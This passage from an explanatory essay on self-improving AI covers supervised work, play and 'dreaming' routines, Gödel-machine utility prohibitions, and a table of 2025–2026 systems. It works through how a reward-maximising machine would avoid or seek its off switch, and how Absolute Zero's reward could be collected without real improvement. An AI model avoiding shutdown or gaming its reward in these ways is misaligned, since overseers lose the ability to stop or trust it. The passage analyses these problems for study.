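Steunebrink and colleagues rely on supervision instead. They divide a machine's activity into work, play and "dreaming". During work, it pursues goals set by people and does not explore. During play, it explores out of curiosity while a person stays close to the off switch and can suggest something more useful to do. When nobody is available to supervise, the machine dreams, which means it is offline and can only process what it has already seen, compress its skills and invent tasks for the next play period. This is a sensible routine for a robot in a laboratory, but it depends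 on a person recognising danger in time. Steunebrink points out in the interview with MIRI that stopping a flawed but powerful successor may be impossible or unethical.

With a Gödel machine, the designer can put prohibitions into the utility function, for example by subtracting 10,000 points for injuring someone. The machine then has to take possible injuries into account before rewriting itself, which PowerPlay's test does not require. But the designer has to choose the numbers correctly. Suppose a machine's expected score from continuing to run is 500 more points, and the designer offers it a reward for letting someone switch it off. With a reward of 400, the machine does better by avoiding the switch, while with 600 it does better by getting someone to press it. Only a reward of exactly 500 removes both incentives, and the correct reward changes whenever the expected score does.

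### Growth as a goal in systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent self-improving systems differ in how close their rules come to rewarding growth for its own sake:

| System | What its rules reward | How its builders judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine and Huxley-Gödel Machine | Passing coding tests | Coding tests |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Passing tests and satisfying evaluators | New tasks and several AI reviewers |
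| Self-Guided Self-Play | Proving given statements, and inventing relevant problems of suitable difficulty | The share of the statements it proved |
| Absolute Zero | Solving problems, and inventing ones it can solve only some of the time | Problems written by people |
| Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data | Predicting what programs output, and writing programs that help the predictor learn | Predictions of text, images and music |

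In the first three rows, people chose tasks or labels for the system to do well on, and growth in ability is a means to doing well on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has no separate reward for self-improvement.

Absolute Zero is closer to PowerPlay because it trains without problems supplied by people. But it rewards problems that the model might learn from, without checking that the model has learned. A model that kept inventing problems it could solve half the time would get a reward of 0.5 for each one even if it never improved.

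The program writer in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* comes closest to having growth as its objective, since it is rewarded for helping the predictor learn. Like Schmidhuber, the researchers hoped this would help with outside tasks, and they judged the result by performance on those tasks. The system could also do very little, because one network could only write short programs and the other could only predict their output.

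The agents on the simulated island were freer. Their instructions described them as curious but set no task, so exploration was in a sense the goal. But this goal came from a few sentences of instructions to an already trained language model. There was no rule for checking whether the agents were gaining skills, and they could spend an hour on something they had already mastered.
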